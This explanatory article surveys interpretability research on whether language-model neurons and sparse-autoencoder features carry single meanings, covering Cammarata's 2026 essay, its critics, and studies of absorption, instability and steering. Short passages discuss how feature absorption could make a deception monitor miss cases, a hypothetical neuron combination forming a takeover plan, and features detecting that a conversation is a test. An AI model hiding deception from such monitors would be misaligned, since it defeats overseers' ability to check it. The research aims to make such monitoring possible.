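Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued in an October 15, 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. He looked again at the images that activate neuron 4e:55, asked what single thing they might show, and within seconds saw a V shape. Both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are pointed.

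The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its value the other way, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V shape is more than a label invented to fit cats and cars, because someone who thought of 4e:55 as a neuron for those two things would not have expected it to respond to flames.

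But the V shape can't be all the neuron detects, because the images from 2020 also contained fur and shiny metal. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. On this account, the neuron has several related meanings rather than one.

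Cammarata's second correction is about the circuit that spread a car feature across dog neurons. For superposition to be useful, some later neuron has to recover the car from the combination. He now says that none does, and that he knows of no other published example of such a circuit. This matters more than the V shape, because a network gains nothing by storing a feature it never uses.

Cammarata's third piece of evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If neurons had mixed unrelated things because the network was too small, this change should not have stopped them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes.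 The smaller ones had broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

That is close to a direct test of what superposition predicts, and the prediction failed. But the test covers only one family of image models, and "easy to interpret" depends on who is judging.

### How "iy" leads to "do it yourself"

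Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron begins with one meaning, extends to something related, and then extends again. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the two would look like an arbitrary mixture to anyone who hadn't seen the middle step.

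Recursive generalization and superposition can thus produce neurons that look the same, but recursive generalization gives a neuron a new meaning because it resembles an old one, whereas superposition combines meanings because they seldom occur together. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1's original architecture, and the deep layers were still messy. When he traced the least readable neurons he could find back through training, he saw that they had taken on new meanings similar to their old ones.

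Researchers can also mistake a readable neuron for a mixture because they don't recognise what its inputs share. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The decoded addresses also contained words with "pr". Another neuron responds to the *Titanic* and seemed to have several unrelated functions. Cammarata found that in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word was "boat". The software had missed this because it looked only at the preceding words.

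These are good explanations of particular neurons, but a few striking examples don't tell us how common such neurons are.

### Ninety percent of what?

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many recent models, each neuron calculates two numbers from the residual stream, a gate $g$ and a second value $u$, and its activation is

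$$a=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\;u.$$

If $g$ is 4 and $u$ is 2, the activation is 7.9. Changing $u$ to −2 makes it −7.9. If $g$ is −4, the fraction is close to zero, so the activation is only −0.14 when $u$ is 2. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron is strongly active, and when the gate is open, $u$ determines the sign. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions.

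Counting poles separately makes a high score easier to reach. If 100 neurons each respond to one topic with positive values and to a different topic with negative values, all 200 poles count as having one meaning, even though every neuron has two. Counting this way is reasonable because the two poles affect the model differently, but the score isn't the percentage of neurons with one meaning.

Cammarata says the share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Weak activations usually reflect more distant associations. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. In the small samples he has studied more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons don't respond to arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted.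 He included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one, and he advises against treating it as precise.

Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. They therefore don't show that the share of readable neurons rose from 1.7% to 90%. The 2023 test was whether an explanation could predict a neuron's activation from token to token, while the 2026 test was whether a pole had one main job. "Words about sea voyages" might correctly describe a neuron's job but still be a poor guide to whether "captain" activates it more than "harbour".

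The models differ too, but Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. The sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four points either way, but a different judgement of what counts as one meaning could change the 70% much more.

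### Switching off the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed on November 10, with tests that rely less on a person's opinion of each neuron. The team, also at Goodfire and including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the neurons form groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token.

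The researchers first tested how much of this activity the model needs. In each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. This switched off 92.2% of the activations but raised the loss by only 2.9%. The model therefore depends mainly on strong activations, which gives researchers a reason to judge neurons by them. The result doesn't show that the remaining neurons are understandable, because each could still respond to an arbitrary mixture of features.

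inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran this test on 23 open models and found two problems with the headline figure. Goodfire's model has one additional expert that is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting that expert, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share needed for the same loss down to 12%, which is still small.

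The second problem is the actual number of neurons. In every family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models that inneratom-ai tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
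|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would include hundreds of thousands of these descriptions. That is too many for a person to read, though software might summarise them.

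Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, any neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The router in Goodfire's model depends less on what the token is, so this explanation may not apply there.

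### Predicting what a neuron will do

Tigges and colleagues next looked at what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons had activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

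AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- **Prediction.** Another model read the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The model used the description to predict the neuron's value at each token where it was strongly active. Putting these predicted values into the network repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve. If switching it off raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible repair could undo 8, the predicted values would undo about 5.8.
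- **Writing new text.** Using the descriptions, the researchers produced text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "cooking" would separate recipes from random passages even if the neuron responded only to baking. The simulation result is much stronger evidence, because the description has to predict roughly how strongly the neuron activates on each token, and the test measures the effect on the model itself. This test is the closest to the 2023 method, although it leaves out weak activations and its score is the share of damage repaired instead of the share of neurons that pass.

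The new text is also good evidence. A description that only summarised a neuron's strongest known inputs would help someone imitate those inputs, but it would be less likely to lead to ones that activate the neuron even more strongly.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes "John" a more likely answer. The neuron would look polysemantic to anyone who compared only the prompts, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

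Shone and Dunlap did this work in Anthropic's fellowship program and published it on November 23. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. Because this figure counts cases rather than neurons, it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. It also covers only what neurons add, so they could still respond to a wide range of inputs.

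They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were not stored in single neurons, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so information can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could be used to detect harmful text and steer a model. The neurons they selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

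Researchers had also returned to neurons in work on circuits. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing, in November 2025, that a circuit made of neurons can be small and still account well for a model's behaviour. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because the comparisons used a layer's combined output, which sums the contributions of many neurons, instead of the neurons' own activations.

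### How loose is "one job"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay's standard for what counts as a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The objection is serious because people are good at finding connections. A cat and a car both have a pointed front, but people also keep both at home and insure them. If raters may use any shared property, almost every neuron will pass. Researchers could check this by adapting Hewitt and Liang's control for probes, which uses random labels. They could mix the strongest inputs of two unrelated neurons and count how often raters still find one job. If raters found one job in half of the mixtures, a score of 90% on real neurons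 would mean much less. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be divided into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to play a single causal role, but its inputs look coherent only to someone who already knows what that role is.

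Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything, and that neurons may have effects in combination that none has alone. His deliberately silly example is a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Anyone checking a model for dangerous behaviour has to consider such rare cases, but Goodfire's tests concentrate on strong activations.

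*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports two harsher criticisms of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Goodfire's November study, which came out after the article, partly answers Potts's criticism but does little to answer Hilton's, because describing neurons one at a time doesn't explain how they work together.

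Goodfire also has money at stake because it sells tools for understanding AI models, and that business looks more promising if models are easy to understand. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about acquiring it or forming a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's financial interest is a reason to give more weight to outsiders' tests. So far, inneratom-ai has confirmed that larger models rely on a smaller share of their neurons, and Shone and Dunlap have found readable neurons in another developer's model, but the 90% estimate still rests on Goodfire's own audits.

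### Readable neurons do not rule out superposition

Cammarata's essay claims that many neurons in language models are readable when strongly active, and this now has good support. Its claim that superposition did not cause the mixtures in InceptionV1 has some support from the retrained networks. But the tests on neurons cannot establish that language models don't use superposition at all, which would be a much stronger conclusion.

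Readable neurons make superposition in the residual stream more likely. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of the neurons have one meaning, as Cammarata estimates, and a hundred neurons share each meaning, there are still about 2,150 meanings. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap, as they do in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that superposition can also occur in a space that has no neurons.

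Information may also be spread across neurons in ways that no list of single neurons would reveal. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, propose that networks compute logical combinations of features using codes, each involving a particular set of neurons. To find such a code, researchers would have to examine the weights of many neurons together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image model, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than those based on principal components. Cammarata might reply that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, has an old architecture that learned poorly.

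Even if every neuron in a model were readable, researchers who want to know what the residual stream contains at a given token would still have to find the directions in which it stores information. There may be far more of these directions than there are dimensions.

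## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the sparse autoencoders that found it

A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to find these directions without a list of categories. Researchers run a trained language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

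### Rebuilding an activation from three entries

The autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each dictionary entry:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ is a constant. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so most entries can be inactive. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its strength, then adds up the results and a constant $c$:

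$$\hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strength of the active entries, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction. Otherwise, the autoencoder could halve every strength and double every length, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some newer designs penalise the number of active entries instead, or allow only a fixed number.

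Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.6, 2.0), and the dictionary has three entries of length 1, with $c = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Entry | Direction | Encoder weights | Constant | Result before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | −1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Only C is active, and the reconstruction is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). The squared error is 0.008 and the penalty is 0.26, totalling 0.268. Adding 1.6 of A to 2.0 of B would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty would be 0.36, so training favours the slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses only C.

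The penalty is necessary because two numbers can't determine three strengths. Infinitely many mixtures of A, B and C give exactly (1.6, 2.0), and the penalty selects one of them. But it also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Lowering C's strength to 2.51 makes the reconstruction a little worse but reduces the total loss to 0.260.

The calculation doesn't determine what C stands for, so researchers collect the passages in which C is most active and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to. They might find that A responds to bridges, B to San Francisco and C to the Golden Gate Bridge. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to name the categories first, but the labels are still guesses and need testing.

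An autoencoder doesn't require researchers to assume in advance which categories a model uses. Templeton and colleagues give an example of how such an assumption can mislead. A model that had learned the board game Othello represented whether each square held a piece belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but researchers studying it had assumed that it would represent the pieces as black or white.

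The autoencoder's training also assumes that a few active entries are better than many. Even if the language model had no separate category for the Golden Gate Bridge and just added its "bridge" direction to its "San Francisco" direction, the autoencoder would still use the single entry C, because training penalizes one active entry less than two.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They suspected that superposition made the neurons hard to read, and they wanted to undo it. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they found the typical feature interpretable.

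They had also tried to train language models with readable neurons from the start, by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons still mixed unrelated things, because mixing can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model predicts that token with certainty but splits its prediction evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The autoencoder avoids this particular problem because its training minimises reconstruction error instead of next-token loss.

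Nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in public use. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the activations reconstructed from them captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features.

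### Testing the bridge label

The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. The passages that activate it most strongly nearly all refer to the bridge. To check the label more systematically, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. The scale ran from 0 (the label had nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the label clearly described the words that activated the feature). The label fitted well when the feature was strongly active. Weaker activations also came from other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

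This test shows that text is usually about the bridge when the feature is strongly active, but not that the feature is active whenever text is about the bridge, which is harder to measure. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature was the most active on average in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. The feature therefore passes a demanding version of the extension test.

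To test the feature's effect, the researchers fixed its strength at ten times the highest value they had observed. Claude then began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also made a demonstration version called Golden Gate Claude, which kept bringing up the bridge in its answers. The researchers had chosen the label only from what activates the feature, so the fact that it also predicted the effect is good evidence for the label. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so we can learn little from the result about how the model uses the feature in an ordinary conversation.

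The evidence for a feature that detects errors in computer code is more complete, because the researchers both raised and lowered the feature's activation. The feature responded when a program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes. When the researchers raised its activation while the model read correct code, the model invented an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the mistake.

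*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples. Most of the bridge feature's activations are weak and occur on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that setting very weak ones to zero hardly worsens the reconstruction. This dispute, like the one about neurons, depends on how much weak activations matter.

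Most of the features were not copies of neurons. Of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Later work on strongly active neurons makes that comparison less decisive than it seemed in 2024.

### Eleven features for San Francisco

The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. The new features point in directions similar to the original's, so they divide a region that the smaller dictionary covered with a single feature.

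A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose 100 of every million tokens concern San Francisco, and each produces the activation (1, 0.3) or (1, −0.3), depending on the subtopic. A single entry along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 per token. If we ignore the penalty, adding a second entry so that each subtopic has its own removes a total error of 9 per million tokens. Using that second entry for a new concept that occurs once per million tokens, with an activation of length 1, would remove an error of only 1, so splitting San Francisco reduces the error more.

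Larger dictionaries split common categories and also include rarer ones, such as a group of earthquake features that the smallest dictionary lacked. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary has about an even chance of including a concept if the concept's frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of working features. They would expect to need about a billion working features to find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. The researchers thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training Claude had.

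Feature splitting makes it doubtful that a model has one correct number of categories. Researchers choose the autoencoder's dictionary size and $\lambda$, and both affect how many categories it finds. The categories still aren't arbitrary, because they can describe real patterns in text at different levels of detail, as "animal", "bird" and "owl" do in Nava and Wyart's trees of concepts. The number of categories depends on where one stops dividing.

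The dictionary's entries can also be split into smaller parts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. The second autoencoder broke the entry for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

### A feature for words that start with S, except "short"

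Splitting does little harm if researchers can find all the pieces. Chanin and colleagues found a problem that is harder to notice. They studied features for the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to respond to words that start with S. It was fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But it didn't respond to "short", even though the model could spell the word and a simple probe could detect its first letter from the model's activations.

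A separate feature for the word "short" represented the first letter in place of the main "starts with S" feature. Its direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active. When the researchers switched it off, the model became much less able to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

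Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is $s+t$. Using one entry for each direction gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry along $s+t$ rebuilds the activation equally well with a strength of $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Entry C in the earlier example replaced A and B for the same reason.

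They confirmed the explanation with four made-up features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature occurred only when a more general one did. With this data, the autoencoder's entry for the general feature no longer responded when the specific feature was present.

Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries, so neither a bigger dictionary nor a stronger sparsity penalty solves the problem. It is particularly serious for safety monitoring, because a feature for deception could look reliable in its strongest examples and still miss a common kind of deception that has its own entry. *Tree SAE* (2026) is one attempt to build the relation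 between general and specific features into the dictionary.

### Good scores from a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual quality measures can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. They trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

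The researchers scored each feature by having a language model describe it from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were ones that activated the feature. In the largest model tested, features from the trained and randomised versions got similar scores. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

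Based on the control, the likely reason is that a given token still starts from the same vector each time in a randomised network, so an autoencoder can find an entry that responds to that token. "The word *lemon*" may then accurately describe that entry, although the network has learned nothing about lemons. The scores did not capture that, in later layers, features from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens than features from the randomised models, which remained tied to one or a few.

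Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score is weak evidence of learned categories, though they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. The bridge feature has much stronger support, because nothing in a random network would make it represent a Greek sentence, a Chinese sentence and a photograph in the same way just because they concern the same bridge. But the researchers who found it ran those checks on only a few features, and nobody can check 12 million by hand.

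### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If autoencoders recovered a model's true list of features, training one twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between its encoder weights and between its dictionary directions.

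Dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries each, shared only 30% of their features. Those trained on a small Pythia model, with 32,000 entries each, shared 42%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest match in another dictionary had nothing to do with law.

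The instability depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with the penalty on strength described above agreed more often than newer ones that allow a fixed number of active entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

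Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial defence. They found that features that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Those that don't reappear have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface details of the text. Together, though, they often span a space that does reappear.

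A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first dictionary uses the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The second uses (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), which are also at right angles to one another. No direction in the second has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the first, so none would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's test. Yet both sets span the same space. The two dictionaries would divide that space into different categories without conflicting over whether the model uses it.

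### When a category is a curve

Some categories don't divide naturally into separate directions. The months, for example, lie on a circle. An autoencoder may give each month its own entry, but the list of entries doesn't show that the months form a circle, so Engels and colleagues had to group similar entries before they could find it.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied how much of an autoencoder's dictionary a feature manifold could use up. A feature manifold is a category whose members form a curve or surface. They trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that adding dictionary entries kept lowering the loss, because each entry could cover a shorter arc. The improvement stopped only after dozens of entries had gone to a single circle.

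This becomes a problem if the entries would otherwise have represented something new. Suppose the loss on a curved feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ entries. The next entry then saves an amount proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$. Suppose also that the frequency of the $i$-th most common ordinary feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so that this is also roughly what an entry for it saves. The autoencoder does best when the two savings are equal, which happens when $i$ is proportional to

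$$n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent is below 1, and a growing share of the dictionary goes to the curve. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in those models. Encouragingly, they found that the autoencoders soon stopped adding entries when the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle. Gerasimov and colleagues' work suggests another way to deal with such shapes, since a group of entries may reliably locate a space even if no single entry describes it.

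### Simple methods win on named concepts

Researchers also hoped to use these features to detect concepts and steer what models write. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the features with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts. To evaluate steering, a language model scored each answer separately from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a model that ignored the instruction and wrote only about the Golden Gate Bridge would do badly.

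The detection score is the chance that a method rates a passage containing the concept higher than one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
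| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

With 144 labelled examples per concept, the difference between two averages beat the autoencoder features on both tasks. This is the same method that gave the food direction in the toy model with three numbers.

The labels seem to have caused much of the problem with detection. Using the examples to choose a better feature from the same dictionary raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. That was still barely better than counting words, and the features that were better at detection were no better for steering. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that the features that respond to a word are often not the ones that make a model produce it. Wu and colleagues say that poor automatic labels partly explain the low scores.

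Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features by comparing their activity with the tags people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features on Gemma 2 9B scored close to LoRA but below prompting. The comparison somewhat favours autoencoders, because the researchers kept only the features that best matched a tag. Prompting also scored higher on their topics than on the original ones, which suggests that their topics were easier. Their method needs thousands of posts already labelled by people, so it loses part of the advantage of not having to name categories in advance.

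Templeton and colleagues had defended autoencoders on different grounds. They tried to find several concepts by subtracting the activations for a few negative examples from those for a few positive ones. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, and steering with them usually failed even where the autoencoder feature worked. The two studies are compatible because *AxBench* provided many more examples. Researchers who know which concept they want and can collect examples have little reason to train an autoencoder. *AxBench* doesn't test how well a method finds concepts nobody has thought to look for.

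### Searching transcripts in 2026

Anthropic still used autoencoders for that kind of search in 2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how its researchers start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important features that were active at the time. They have found features for distress and for recognising that a conversation is a test. They can then use such a feature as a probe to monitor other transcripts, or trace how it contributed to the behaviour. The researchers also used autoencoder features in the safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

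The work is slow, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore tried averaging the activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model gave 95 instead of 88 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the autoencoder trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

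Another model compared the two sets of features as descriptions of a message and chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for identifying which of ten messages they came from, with 74% correct against 95% for ordinary features, which often preserve specific words. These are early results from a small open model, and Anthropic presents them as informal. Still, a feature for wrong answers is more useful than many features for digits to an investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong.

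## When categories form during a training run

Researchers study checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved during training, to find out when the model learned each category, because the dictionary of the finished model doesn't show this. Many of these studies use Pythia, a family of models whose developers published 154 checkpoints for each model, from the random weights at step 0 to the final weights at step 143,000. Each step adjusts the weights once, after about 2 million tokens of text.

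### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Training a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and looking for the first one with a feature for a category doesn't reliably show when the model learned that category, because two autoencoders can learn different features even from identical activations. Suppose the autoencoder for step 2,000 has a feature for plural nouns and the one for step 1,000 doesn't. The model may have learned the category between those steps, or the two autoencoders may have divided the same space differently. Matching features by direction doesn't solve the problem, because a model can change the direction it uses for a category as training continues.

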